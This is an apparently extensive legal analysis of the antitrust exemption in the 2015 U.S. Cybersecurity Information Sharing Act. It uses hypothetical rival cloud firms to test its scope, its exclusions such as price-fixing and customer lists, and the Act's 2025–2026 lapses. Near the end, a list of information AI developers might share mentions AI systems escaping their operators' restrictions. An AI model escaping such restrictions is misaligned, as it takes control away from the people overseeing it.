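The U.S. Code definition of "antitrust laws" has three parts:

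- The main federal antitrust statutes, including the Sherman Act.
- Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, but only where it deals with unfair methods of competition. Section 5 also prohibits deceiving consumers. If C had promised its customers never to reveal their names, the antitrust exemption would not stop the FTC from alleging deception.
- State antitrust law, "but only to the extent that such law is consistent with" the federal laws above.

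The limit on state law is hard to interpret and easy to miss. A law-firm summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance described protected sharing as "not a federal or state antitrust violation" without mentioning the limit.

If "consistent with" means that a state's law must match federal law, the exemption covers only state laws that add little to federal law, and not the stricter ones that companies have more reason to fear. Many states, for example, let people who bought a product through a middleman sue for damages, which federal law generally does not allow. If the phrase means only that state law must not contradict federal law, the exemption covers most stricter laws too, because a company can usually obey both. "To the extent" suggests that a court could exempt C from some rules in a state statute and still apply the others.

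The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice describe the covered state laws as those "consistent with or modeled on" the federal ones, which doesn't settle whether the exemption applies to stricter state laws. The broader reading, that it does, fits Congress's purpose better, since an exemption that fails against the strictest laws would not reassure many companies. But the narrower reading fits the wording at least as naturally.

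Section 108(k) of the Act may reduce the problem, because it overrides any state law that "restricts or otherwise expressly regulates" an activity the Act authorizes. Section 104(c) authorizes companies to share indicators and defensive measures, so a state antitrust law that stopped C from sending D the intruder's addresses would seem to restrict an authorized activity. A plaintiff could reply that "otherwise expressly" implies that the restriction must be express too, and that general antitrust statutes don't mention threat data. C has a weaker case for its engineers' assistance, because section 104(c) doesn't mention assistance.

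### The wider shield in section 106(b)

C's lawyer would also rely on section 106(b), which isn't specific to antitrust. Under the U.S. Code text, nobody can maintain a "cause of action" in any court against a private entity for sharing or receiving an indicator or defensive measure in accordance with the Act, and courts must dismiss such suits "promptly". The Congressional Research Service had warned in March 2015 that companies sharing threat data might face civil or even criminal liability under various federal and state laws, and section 106(b) deals with the civil suits.

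The exemption and the shield protect against different claims. The table gives examples of possible claims against C, assuming that C has complied with the rest of the Act.

| Claim against C | Does section 104(e) protect C? | Does section 106(b) protect C? |
|---|---|---|
| A customer alleges that sending the addresses broke federal antitrust law | Yes | Yes |
| Prosecutors bring federal antitrust charges over the same message | Yes | Probably not, because "cause of action" normally means a civil claim |
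| Someone whose email address appeared in the message sues for invasion of privacy | No | Yes |
| A customer alleges that lending the engineers broke federal antitrust law | Yes | No |
| D sues because the engineers crashed its storage system | No | No |

C may not need the antitrust exemption for indicators and defensive measures. Section 104(c) lets companies share them "notwithstanding any other provision of law", and the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice read those words as overriding any conflicting federal law, civil or criminal. On that reading, the exemption in section 104(e) mainly adds certainty for those two categories and matters most for assistance. A plaintiff could object that Congress would have had little reason to write a detailed antitrust exemption if section 104(c) already overrode antitrust law.

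The Act's liability protection may not cover breach of contract. Section 108(g) preserves existing and future contracts, so a customer whose name C had promised to keep secret might sue for breach if C shared it. C would cite the ban on lawsuits in section 106(b), but neither section clearly prevails. C could avoid the dispute by writing permission to share threat data into its customer contracts.

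### Few formalities and three duties

C doesn't have to notify an agency or file anything before it contacts D. The Electric Power Research Institute waited for a Justice Department letter in 2000, but C can send its warning within minutes. The companies don't need a written agreement, a neutral intermediary or a government participant. They don't have to mention the Act either. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice confirm that reports to the government need no specific language, and section 104(e) doesn't require any between companies. The drawback of requiring no notice is that antitrust enforcers may never learn that two rivals have started sharing information.

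The Act also has no express good-faith test. The bill that the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence approved in March 2015 would have let courts hear suits over gross negligence or willful misconduct. The law firm Wiggin and Dana noted that Congress deleted this exception from the final Act. The purpose test still excludes a company that uses security as a pretext, but a company does not lose the exemption through carelessness alone.

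Three duties do apply to the sharing of indicators, according to the U.S. Code:

- Security. C and D must both use a security control to protect the information from unauthorized access. This duty also covers defensive measures.
- Personal information. Before sending an indicator, C must remove anything that it knows to be personal information about a specific individual and that is not directly related to a threat. It can check by hand or use software set up to do the job.
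- The sender's restrictions. If C lawfully limits the warning to D's security staff, D must respect that limit. This duty covers defensive measures too.

The duty to remove information protects people's privacy rather than competition, and the Act has no matching duty to search a message for prices or business plans. C must still keep those out because they fall outside the definition of an indicator, or because the carve-out excludes them. The Act also doesn't require D to separate its security staff from its sales staff. D may use the information for cybersecurity purposes, but section 104(d)(3) leaves other laws in force for most uses beyond monitoring and defending systems. If C and D both decided to drop a software supplier after discussing its flaws, the exemption would protect the discussion but probably not an agreement to stop buying.

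### Whether a breach forfeits the exemption

Suppose C notices a customer's home address in the logs, knows that it has nothing to do with the intruder, and sends the logs to D anyway. C has broken its duty to remove personal information and has clearly lost the liability protection in section 106(b), which applies only to sharing "conducted in accordance with" the Act.

Section 104(e) doesn't contain those words. It covers exchanges "for cybersecurity purposes under this subchapter", meaning the Act. The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice take the strict view that a company that fails to remove such information loses the liability shield "as well as the other protections" for sharing that complies with the Act. They list the antitrust exemption among those protections. On their reading, an exchange is "under" the Act only if it follows the Act's rules.

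C's reading seems slightly better. Congress made compliance an explicit condition in section 106(b) and left it out of section 104(e), and courts usually assume that such differences are deliberate. The strict view would also have a strange result, because a privacy mistake could expose C to an antitrust suit over an exchange that did no harm to competition. D learns nothing about C's prices or plans from a customer's home address. A cautious lawyer would still follow the departments.

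Forfeiture would not make the exchange illegal. The Act creates no penalty for sharing that breaks its rules, and a plaintiff would still have to prove an antitrust violation under the ordinary tests, as was the case before 2015. According to the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice, if C had sent its warning through an industry sharing center that then mishandled it, only the center would lose its liability shield.

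No known court decision applies section 104(e) or section 106(b), so courts do not seem to have settled this point or any other about the exemption. The lack of decisions may mean that the exemption deters weak lawsuits, or that few people would have sued over threat data anyway.

A first case could still arise after the Act expires, since private plaintiffs generally have four years to bring a federal antitrust claim for damages. A stopgap measure keeps the Act's protections in place only until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Under section 111(b), however, the Act continues to protect authorized sharing done while it was in force.

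### When the government gets a copy

If C also sends its warning to the federal government, the U.S. Code exempts the indicators and defensive measures in it from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act and similar state laws, so a journalist or competitor can't obtain them by filing a request. C doesn't give up trade secret protection or legal privilege by sharing them with the government. Section 104(d)(4) similarly protects information shared with state and local governments from disclosure under public-records laws.

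Congress also limited what officials can do with the information. Under the U.S. Code, no federal, state or local government may use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, although it can inform new rules on the security of information systems. Federal agencies may use it only for listed purposes, such as cybersecurity, responding to a specific threat of death or serious economic harm, and prosecuting certain crimes, including identity theft and espionage. The list doesn't include antitrust offences, so if C sent an indicator to the Department of Homeland Security, the Justice Department probably couldn't use that copy to build a price-fixing case.

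C must generally use the Department of Homeland Security's reporting system to keep the broad liability protection in section 106(b) for this message. The exceptions are follow-up discussions of an indicator it has already shared and reports to its own federal regulator. A company that sends a first warning straight to the FBI loses the liability protection for that message but keeps the protections against disclosure and regulatory use.

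These secrecy protections don't cover the message C sent directly to D. If C's lawyers wrote the account of the break-ins, sharing it with D might waive legal privilege, because the Act preserves privilege only for information given to the federal government. Antitrust investigators can still demand the companies' messages to each other from either C or D.

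## Price-fixing and the other conduct left unprotected

In the U.S. Code, the antitrust exemption begins "Except as provided in section 1507(e)". Section 1507(e), in the Code's *Construction and preemption*, is section 108(e) of the 2015 Act, a single sentence listing what the Act does not permit. It lists price-fixing, allocating a market, monopolizing and boycotting, as well as exchanges of three kinds of competitively sensitive information, meaning facts that help rivals coordinate instead of compete.

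### The seven items

Congress defined none of these terms in the Act, so a court would probably give them their usual antitrust meanings. Security work by the rival cloud companies C and D could involve all seven.

- Price-fixing. C and D both add a second login check and agree to charge customers an extra $2 a month for it. They have fixed only one part of their prices, but that is enough.
- Allocating a market between competitors. C knows most about attacks on hospitals and D about attacks on banks, so C agrees to stop selling to banks and D to hospitals. Hospitals and banks may get better protection, but each group has one fewer company to choose from.
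- Monopolizing a market, or attempting to. Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids this, and a company can violate it alone. If C dominated the market, it might report a small rival's harmless traffic as malicious so that other companies block the rival's servers.
- Boycotting. C and D agree to stop buying from a software supplier until it fixes its security.
- Exchanges of price or cost information. While comparing defences, C tells D what it spends on each customer's storage, and D works out how far C could cut its prices.
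- Exchanges of customer lists. C sends D a list of all its storage customers so that D can look for accounts the intruder has opened under the same names.
- Exchanges of information regarding future competitive planning. C warns D about a weakness in a login system they both use, and adds that it will launch a better one in March. The weakness is a cyber threat indicator, but the launch is a plan that D can prepare for.

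The last three also worry lawyers when competitors considering a merger need to inspect each other's businesses. The law firm Kramer Levin's *Pre-Merger Information Exchange Between Competitors* advises that companies can rarely justify sharing their sales to individual customers, even with people who need to know, and should share detailed product costs only for a compelling reason.

### What happens to conduct on the list

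Section 108(e) is misleadingly headed "Prohibited conduct", since it creates no offence or penalty. It provides that nothing in the Act "shall be construed to permit" the listed conduct, so the law treats C and D as it would have without the Act. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called the section a "rule of construction" to be read together with the exemption. *Congress Authorizes Cybersecurity Information Sharing and Other Cybersecurity Measures* (Brown 2015), a note for clients of the law firm Wiley, similarly described it as clarifying what the exemption does not permit.

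Ordinary antitrust law treats some of the seven items more harshly than others. If C and D agree on the $2 charge, or divide hospitals and banks between them, they face the per se rule and possibly criminal charges. Courts condemn some boycotts automatically but weigh the effects of others. They usually judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason, so an exchange on the list may still be lawful. If C told D on one occasion what it had paid for email filters the year before, the exemption would probably not apply, but a plaintiff would struggle to show that the disclosure raised the price anyone paid for cloud storage.

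Companies can have good reasons to reveal future prices. In a paper on disclosures that competitors may see, the Justice Department noted that companies often tell customers about coming price increases so the customers can adjust their plans. Section 108(a) of the 2015 Act also preserves "otherwise lawful disclosures", so a company can't lose a right to share something merely because it appears on the list of unprotected conduct.

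The list limits how courts may read the whole Act, not only the antitrust exemption. Without the list, C could argue that section 104(c), which authorizes companies to share indicators despite any other law, also authorized an indicator that contained a customer list. By sharing such an indicator, C might also lose the liability shield in section 106(b), which depends on compliance with the Act, even against a customer who sued over privacy instead of competition.

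Suppose C sends D the intruder's internet addresses and carelessly includes an unannounced storage price in the same message. The exemption doesn't cover the price, but it probably still covers the addresses, because nothing in section 108(e) removes protection from the rest of a message. If C's warnings regularly contained prices, though, a court might doubt that C was sending them for a cybersecurity purpose.

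The exemption also does not stop a plaintiff from using a protected message as evidence. If C and D raised prices together, their security emails could help show that they had a channel for agreeing to do so. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of 1998 restricted the use of some company statements in private civil suits against the companies that made them. The antitrust provisions of the 2015 Act contain no similar rule.

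### Where the list came from

The three kinds of information resemble a list in the U.S. *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*. Congress wanted competitors to do more research together, but it did not exempt them from antitrust law. It told courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and limited plaintiffs to actual damages if the partners had notified the government. It also excluded some activities from the definition of joint research, including exchanging information about costs, prices, sales, profitability, marketing and distribution.

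That exclusion applied only to information "not reasonably required" for the research. Two carmakers developing an engine together could therefore compare the cost of its parts if the project reasonably required it. Congress kept this condition when it extended the law to other joint ventures (U.S. Congress, *National Cooperative Research and Production Act*, 2019). Section 108(e) has no such condition.

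The four kinds of conduct are closer to those listed in the 1998 Act. Its antitrust exemption did not apply to conduct that "involves or results in" an agreement to boycott anyone, allocate a market, or fix prices or output. In *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, President Bill Clinton (1998) presented these limits as protection for consumers.

The 1998 limits did not mention exchanges of information. An article on the legal website FindLaw nevertheless told companies that the exemption did not protect exchanges of prices or customer lists. That was probably right, because such exchanges would rarely have met the requirement that companies act solely to deal with the Year 2000 problem.

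Senator Saxby Chambliss proposed a different approach in a July 2012 amendment, printed in the Congressional Record's *Text of Amendments* (2012). His exemption for sharing threat information closely resembled the later one but had no list of unprotected conduct. It instead barred companies from using what they received to gain "an unfair competitive advantage" at the expense of the company that had authorized the sharing. This would have protected C if D misused C's warning, but not their customers if C and D used the warnings to raise prices together.

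The list of unprotected conduct had reached its final form by July 2014. The U.S. Congress text of S. 2588, a Senate bill that never reached a floor vote, contains the same seven items in the same words as the enacted law. The March 2015 bill from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence also repeated them. That bill exempted exchanges of indicators and assistance, and the final text, in the U.S. Code's *6 USC 1504*, added exchanges of defensive measures.

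The committee's report repeats the list without explaining why any item is on it, so it is little help when a security message also contains something on the list. Because the exemption begins "Except as provided in", the list prevails in any direct conflict. But C and D can still dispute whether the list covers a particular message.

### A breach report that names customers

Suppose the intruder has broken into forty businesses' storage accounts at C. Some of those businesses probably also rent storage from D and use the same passwords there. C doesn't know which ones, so it wants to send D all forty names.

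C would argue that a "customer list" is a company's record of whom it sells to, while these forty names record whom the intruder attacked. The names would therefore describe the harm caused by an incident, which is one of the attributes in the definition of an indicator. C could add that section 108(e) removes protection only from "exchanges" of customer lists, whereas section 104(e) protects companies that "exchange or provide" information. On this reading, section 108(e) would not cover a one-way warning, which only provides names.

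A plaintiff would reply that all forty businesses are C's customers, and that D's sales staff would want to know which of them have just had a bad experience with C. Congress also had a 1984 model for allowing necessary exchanges but did not use it here. Another weakness in the argument about one-way warnings is that the purpose test in section 104(e)(2) applies to "information that is exchanged". If that phrase left out one-way warnings, the test would not apply to them at all. Congress probably used "exchange" loosely to mean any sharing between companies.

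The text favours the plaintiff on the full set of forty names. C has a stronger case if it warns D about one business that it knows D already serves, since a single name is hardly a list. C could avoid the problem by warning all forty businesses itself and asking them to contact D.

A report on the cost of a breach raises a similar difficulty. The government's guidance treats the cost of repairing damage as shareable, but section 108(e) excludes exchanges of "cost information" without qualification, which read literally includes a repair bill. But the full phrase is "price or cost information", which suggests that it covers only the costs companies consider when setting prices. D could learn little about C's future prices from a one-off bill for replacing servers, so the narrower reading seems better. A regular exchange of security budgets would be harder to defend.

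### A joint decision to drop a supplier

C and D buy a remote-access program from the same supplier. They find that intruders can get past its password check, and the supplier refuses to fix it. They agree that neither will buy the program again until the supplier fixes the flaw.

They could argue that removing a dangerous program from their own networks is a defensive measure, and that each gives the other "assistance" by helping to pressure the supplier. One customer's complaint may achieve nothing, but losing two large customers could force the supplier to act. Their motive is also security, whereas companies often organise boycotts to hurt a competitor or get a lower price.

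The statutory text weighs against C and D because section 108(e) excludes "boycotting" with no exception for good motives, and an agreement not to buy is more than an exchange of information. They would have to defend the agreement under ordinary antitrust law. They might succeed, especially if it was brief and they bought only a small share of the supplier's output.

The exemption still protects their discussion of the flaw, and it probably also covers C's message that it has uninstalled the program. D can then decide for itself, as the energy companies promised to do in their 2000 proposal to the Justice Department. Under the 1998 wording, a plaintiff could have argued that the messages lost protection too, because they resulted in an agreement to boycott. Under Section 108(e), a later agreement doesn't remove protection from the messages that led to it.

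The difficulty is proving whether C and D had an agreement. If C writes "we have removed it and think everyone should", and D drops the supplier the next day, the supplier will say they did. C would be safer sending the technical facts without the recommendation.

### An agreed date for releasing a patch

C and D also distribute backup programs built on the same open-source code, and a researcher tells both about a flaw in it. C has a patch ready, but D needs ten more days. If C releases its patch now, attackers can compare the old and new versions, find the flaw and use it against D's customers. D asks C to wait so they can release their patches on the same day.

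A plaintiff could call the release date "information regarding future competitive planning". Companies compete partly on how quickly they fix flaws, and C has agreed to give up its lead and leave its customers exposed for ten more days. If C always waits for D, it also has less reason to pay for a faster security team.

C and D would stress the word "competitive". D wants to know the release date because of the attackers, and it could hardly use the date of a free patch to win C's customers. The patch is a defensive measure, and companies can't release it safely without knowing when others will be ready. By waiting, C also helps D mitigate a threat, so the wait may count as assistance.

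The text supports exempting C and D's exchange of the date, but it is less certain that their agreement to wait is covered. The 1998 exemption expressly covered "making and implementing an agreement", while the 2015 exemption covers only exchanging or providing indicators, defensive measures and assistance. However, delaying a product most resembles limiting output, and Congress listed agreements on output as unprotected in 1998 but not in 2015. A ten-day wait fits "assistance" better than it fits anything on the 2015 list of unprotected conduct, so the exemption probably covers it. The exemption would not cover an agreement to hold back new paid features until the same date, because D doesn't need that to protect anyone.

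### What the list adds

Section 108(e) adds little for most of the conduct it names, because a court could reject claims to protection for that conduct without it. An agreement on prices is not a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure, and a company's price list is not "necessary to describe or identify" an intruder. A company that divided up customers would not be acting for a cybersecurity purpose.

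Section 108(e) matters more where the rest of the exemption is loosely worded, and the clearest example is the undefined word "assistance". C and D could plausibly describe their joint pressure on the supplier as assistance with a real threat, but a court could answer that argument directly from the section's list. The list also makes the exemption easier to explain to engineers, who may not know what makes information competitively sensitive but can remember not to send a customer list.

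A plaintiff might argue that section 108(e) must remove something the exemption would otherwise protect, such as the forty names in C's breach report, because courts prefer not to read a clause as having no effect. That argument has some force, but legislators often add a clause only to rule out a misreading, and the committee's description of section 108(e) as a rule of construction suggests that they did so here.

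The absolute wording works well for prices, because D will almost never need C's prices to stop an intruder. It works less well for customer names, which a warning sometimes has to include. The 1984 condition would have let C send the names that D reasonably required, but C would have risked a lawsuit over which names those were.

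## The Act's record, its lapses and its expiry date

No court has ruled on the exemption, so evidence about it has to come from what companies share. Federal auditors have counted some of the sharing that passes through the government, but hardly anyone has measured what companies share directly with each other, which is mainly what the exemption covers.

### What the government counts

Most of the numbers come from Automated Indicator Sharing, a voluntary programme that the Department of Homeland Security runs under the 2015 Act. According to the Congressional Research Service, a company signs an agreement, sets up a server and connects it to its security equipment. Agencies and companies send indicators to a central server, which distributes them to everyone in the programme. If an agency uploads the address of a malicious server, a hospital's equipment could block it before anyone at the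 hospital reads a warning.

Most of the indicators shared through the programme come from government agencies. Antitrust law has almost no bearing on these, since a federal agency that warns a bank does not compete with it. The exemption might matter for the smaller share that companies supply, such as when the server passes one bank's indicator to other banks.

Inspectors general, who audit federal agencies from within, report on the Act every two years. Each examines one agency, and the inspector general for the intelligence agencies compiles the results into a joint report. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, summarised the joint reports in a short review, *Cybersecurity* (2025). The joint reports from 2017 to 2023 include estimates of how many indicators and defensive measures five agencies shared through the automated programme. According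 to the 2023 report, agencies' sharing of threat data was timely and adequate, and they removed personal information first.

That is mildly reassuring for people who worried about privacy in 2015, and the Congressional Research Service adds that recent reviews have found no personal information shared in violation of the Act. But agencies' compliance doesn't show that many companies use the programme.

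The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, argues for renewal in *Why Congress Must Protect Cyber Sharing*. It credits the programme with moving millions of indicators a year among more than 200 participants outside the federal government. Some of those participants are industry sharing centers with many members of their own, so the indicators probably reach far more than 200 organizations.

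The number of indicators is a poor measure of how much anyone learns. One attacker may use thousands of internet addresses, each of which can count as an indicator, but defenders may learn more from a single account of a new technique than from all of them. A round annual figure also can't show whether use is rising or falling.

GAO concluded that the Act had "positively contributed" to sharing between federal and nonfederal bodies. It reasoned that nonfederal bodies had no readily available way to share threat information before the Act, and that the Act led to automated tools. GAO probably gives the Act too much credit, since industry sharing centers had already been passing on warnings for years. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Department of Homeland Security was also already building its automated programme under older legal powers.

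Agencies also reported barriers to sharing. GAO described remedies that included making it easier to declassify threat data, improving the data's quality and timeliness, and simplifying the steps for joining the programme. The government also signed agreements with 15 threat intelligence companies to make the tool easier for agencies to use. None of this concerns antitrust, which is to be expected because the agencies were reporting their own difficulties, and antitrust law isn't one of them.

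Figures for the automated programme leave out a lot of other sharing. In 2023 GAO reviewed 14 federal agencies and found that all of them shared threat information through briefings. Difficulties with sharing had lasted so long that GAO questioned whether the government had the right mix of centralised and industry-by-industry sharing.

### What companies tell each other

If the cloud companies C and D warned each other about intruders every day for ten years, government counts would include those warnings only if one of the companies also sent copies to an agency. This lack of records makes the exemption hard to evaluate.

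The available evidence on the Act's effects comes mainly from people who run information-sharing groups, or who advise or lobby for the groups' members. The law firm Wiley wrote in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* that companies had shared more over the past decade and had often relied on the Act's protections. This is plausible, but cyberattacks also became a bigger problem over that decade, so sharing would probably have increased even without the Act.

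Supporters of the Act, including CSIS and Wiley, also credit it with helping the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into US telecommunications networks. Wiley's evidence is an FBI official's praise for the telecommunications industry, which had invited FBI technical teams in to help. The Act's other protections may have contributed to this cooperation between companies and the government, but the cooperation is weak evidence that companies needed an antitrust exemption to talk to each other.

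GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published in November, draws on a literature review, interviews and a multi-day meeting of experts. Several experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for defenders who use AI tools. Better sharing of threat information was one of the 16 options GAO listed for policymakers. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), the experts thought uncertainty about liability was a major reason companies hesitated to share information about AI tools voluntarily, and one of GAO's options was long-term liability protection.

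These are informed people's opinions, not measurements. They suggest that the 2015 Act has not settled companies' legal worries, perhaps partly because companies can no longer count on it staying in force.

### Three short renewals

Congress gave the Act an expiry date of 30 September 2025. Since then it has been in force only for short periods.

| Dates | In force? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | Yes | Original term |
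| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | No | Congress had not renewed it |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | Yes | Extension in the bill that ended a government shutdown |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | No | The extension had run out |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | Yes | Extension in a spending law |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | Yes | Extension in a stopgap spending law |

Much of the government's funding also runs out on 11 December. Congress had not passed another stopgap by 30 November (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Senator Mike Rounds expected one that would last until February or March, and the administration had reportedly suggested 31 March. A new stopgap could extend the Act again, as the last one did, but only if Congress included an extension in it.

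Wiley described the February renewal as retroactive to 30 September 2025, which means it also covers sharing during the lapses. This helps a company sued later over a warning it sent in October 2025. But the retroactive protection can't have done much to encourage the warning at the time, because nobody knew whether Congress would renew the Act, or on what terms.

### What happened when the protections disappeared

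The lapses are a kind of natural experiment. If the Act's protections made companies share more, sharing should have fallen when the protections lapsed and recovered when they returned. The first lapse, which lasted six weeks in autumn 2025, is the better test because the second lasted only a few days.

Suppose C found an intruder on its servers that October and wanted to warn D. The ordinary antitrust tests applied again, and C could no longer rely on the exemption or the shield against lawsuits.

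Morrison Foerster wrote in *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* that sharing was still permissible after the lapse but carried more risk, "particularly for information sharing by and among private sector companies." The law firm recommended that companies involve their lawyers, write down their reasons for sharing and review their existing agreements. C could have followed this advice and still warned D, but more slowly.

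*The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, found that uncertainty about the Act's future slowed sharing but did not make it collapse. A director at the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, reported that companies were bringing lawyers into more discussions before sharing anything. The chief security officer of Health-ISAC, the health industry's sharing center, saw companies become less willing to share with the federal government. Agencies also seemed to be sending less information back.

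A year later, Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, had not seen "too much change". He told Roll Call that the uncertainty may have discouraged other organizations from starting to share or from sharing more (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

These accounts are fairly consistent. Companies that already had agreements, contacts and habits kept sharing, while newcomers may have waited. But the accounts come from only a few people, most of whom want Congress to renew the Act, and nobody seems to have published counts of company-to-company messages before, during and after the lapse.

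Even good counts would have been hard to interpret. The Act lapsed on the day a government shutdown began, and the shutdown could explain much of the drop in information from agencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of the Department of Homeland Security that handles most of this work, had also been losing staff, and Daniel blamed staffing and budgets, rather than the lapse, for a fall in its alerts. Many companies probably expected Congress to renew the Act soon, and six weeks is a short time to dismantle a programme that took years to build. A permanent repeal could therefore have a much larger effect than the lapse did.

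### Antitrust or liability?

The antitrust exemption lapsed on the same day as the shield against lawsuits, the limits on regulators and the protection from public-records requests, so no one can tell from any overall change in sharing how much the exemption contributed.

The antitrust exemption covers only exchanges between private entities, whereas a company that reports to the government may also worry about privacy suits, regulators and public records. If antitrust had been the main concern when the Act lapsed, sharing between companies should have fallen more than sharing with the government. Health-ISAC instead noticed less willingness to share with the government. This is weak evidence that other worries mattered more, and the government shutdown weakens it further, because companies may have doubted that anyone at the agencies would read their reports.

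A sharper test would compare exchanges between rivals with exchanges between companies that don't compete. A bank that warns its software supplier has little reason to fear an antitrust suit, but it may still fear a privacy suit. If warnings between rival banks fell more during a lapse than warnings from banks to their suppliers, that would suggest an antitrust effect. This comparison would require sharing centers' private message records.

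Officials' warnings don't separate the two effects either. According to The Cipher Brief, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the federal cybersecurity agency, said the agency's work would be harder if companies feared "regulatory or legal risk" from sharing. American Banker's *US cybersecurity progress is 'slipping,' report warns* did mention antitrust protection, but grouped it with liability protection as letting banks share threat information with each other.

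The lapse is consistent with the view that antitrust was a real but minor obstacle. It doesn't support the idea that rivals depend on the exemption for day-to-day sharing. In May 2026, after both lapses, the Congressional Research Service still warned that companies' ability to exchange information and technical help on threats "may collapse" without the Act's explicit authorizations. That seems too pessimistic for a short lapse, though it might be right about a long one.

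### The deadlock in the Senate

Members of both parties, the Trump administration's cyber officials and much of American business support renewal. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

Paul will accept a long-term renewal only with an amendment to stop the government from trying to restrict speech. He told Roll Call that the amendment would make it illegal to send the FBI to threaten social media companies. His complaint is largely about the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which he accuses of pressing companies to remove posts during the Biden administration. The Biden administration denied that this work had infringed on free speech and said the work had ended.

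The agency and the Act share the initials CISA, and Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of conflating them. Peters has two bills to extend the Act through September 2035. One makes no other changes, while the other, introduced during the 2025 shutdown, would also have made the liability protections retroactive and renamed the Act. Paul cancelled a committee meeting in 2025 at which Peters expected a vote on renewal. The House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved a bill that would make some changes to the Act and extend it through 2035, but the bill has not reached the House floor.

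Supporters have therefore turned to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. The House passed its version in July 2026 with a ten-year extension of the Act. The Senate's version has no such extension, so negotiators from the two chambers would have to agree to keep it. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups wrote to the leaders of the armed services committees on 1 November to ask them to keep the extension. The groups argued that defenders have to share information faster because AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly, and that they need legal certainty to do so.

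Two days later, Democrats won control of both chambers. Senator Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored the simpler of Peters's two bills, is now in line to lead the committee in January. Michael Garcia, a lobbyist and former government cyber official, suggested in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) that Republican leaders could overrule Paul before then. Renewal looks more likely in 2027 than it did a year earlier, but Paul has held up cybersecurity bills before while in the minority.

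Paul's objection is about social media, not antitrust. Because of that dispute, companies that want to exchange file hashes have twice lost their antitrust exemption and may lose it again.

### Should an exemption expire?

There is a good case for putting an expiry date on an antitrust exemption, because Congress has to guess whether the exemption will help rivals protect people or help them coordinate at customers' expense. If Congress guesses wrong, the customers who pay higher prices may never find out why, while the companies that benefit have a strong reason to defend the exemption. An expiry date makes those companies return to Congress and justify renewing it. This matters more under the 2015 Act because companies needn't tell antitrust enforcers that they are using the exemption.

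The Congressional Research Service noted that a shorter extension would give Congress time to see how the Act works alongside newer rules, such as mandatory reporting of cyber incidents. Daniel favoured renewing the Act unchanged for a medium term, so that lawmakers could then update it for AI without a deadline a few weeks away.

The 2015 Act's expiry date prompted some review. GAO published its summary less than three months before the original deadline, and the House committee proposed changes. But CNAS argued in May 2026 that the date had produced uncertainty instead of reliable reform, "the worst of both worlds". It recommended making the core of the Act permanent, or at least renewing it for much longer periods, and pointed out that the 2022 law on mandatory incident reporting has no expiry date. Congress can still amend a permanent law, as it did with the 1984 law on joint research.

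Short renewals do the most damage to long-term projects. Suppose C and D want to build a shared system that checks new customers against known intruders. It would take six months to build, and they would expect to use it for years, but in early December 2026 the exemption is certain to last only until the 11th. Section 111(b) would still protect what they had already shared, but at each lapse they would have to decide whether to switch the system off. A lawyer might reasonably let C send D a single warning but advise against building the system. Daniel's impression that established groups carried on while newcomers held back fits this reasoning.

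This problem would be worse for a new statute covering another industry. Banks and cloud companies could fall back on contacts and habits from before 2015. Companies sharing a kind of information for the first time would have to hire people, agree on formats and learn to trust each other, and would get little in return until others joined. If their exemption had to be renewed every year, many would probably wait to see whether it lasted.

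The 1998 exemption for work on the Year 2000 problem could be temporary without this drawback, because everybody knew roughly when the problem would be over. Cyberattacks have no such end, so any expiry date for an exemption covering them is somewhat arbitrary. Ten years seems long enough to build a sharing programme. The trouble began when the ten years ended and Congress tied each renewal to a government funding deadline.

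A drafter could keep the review and reduce the risk of a lapse by requiring a public report a year or two before the statute expires, and by extending the protections for another year if Congress has not voted by the deadline. A senator with an unrelated demand would have less to bargain with. But Congress would also feel less pressure to decide, so a temporary exemption might slowly become permanent.

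A review also needs data. After ten years, Congress has almost none on whether rivals used their antitrust exemption, what they used it for, or what effect this had on prices. Each sharing group could file an annual report giving the number of members and messages and the general kinds of information exchanged, which would not delay any warning. This would still leave out companies that share privately in pairs, as C and D do, unless they also had to file.

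## Which AI information the Act already covers

AI developers could help each other avoid harm by exchanging three kinds of information:

- Security threats: attempts to attack, steal or misuse a developer's models, and the weaknesses that make such attempts possible.
- AI incidents: events in which an AI system caused, or came close to causing, serious harm or escaped its operators' restrictions.
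- Dangerous capability findings: test results showing that a model can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful.

Congress wrote the 2015 definitions with hackers in mind, but they cover some information about AI models because the models run on computers. To use the antitrust exemption, an AI developer must give a rival a cyber threat indicator, a defensive measure or assistance with a cybersecurity threat, and do so to protect an information system.

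### What developers share now

The US companies Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit founded in 2023. In March 2025, all the Forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement. Their experts and lawyers spent about a year working out what it should cover, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

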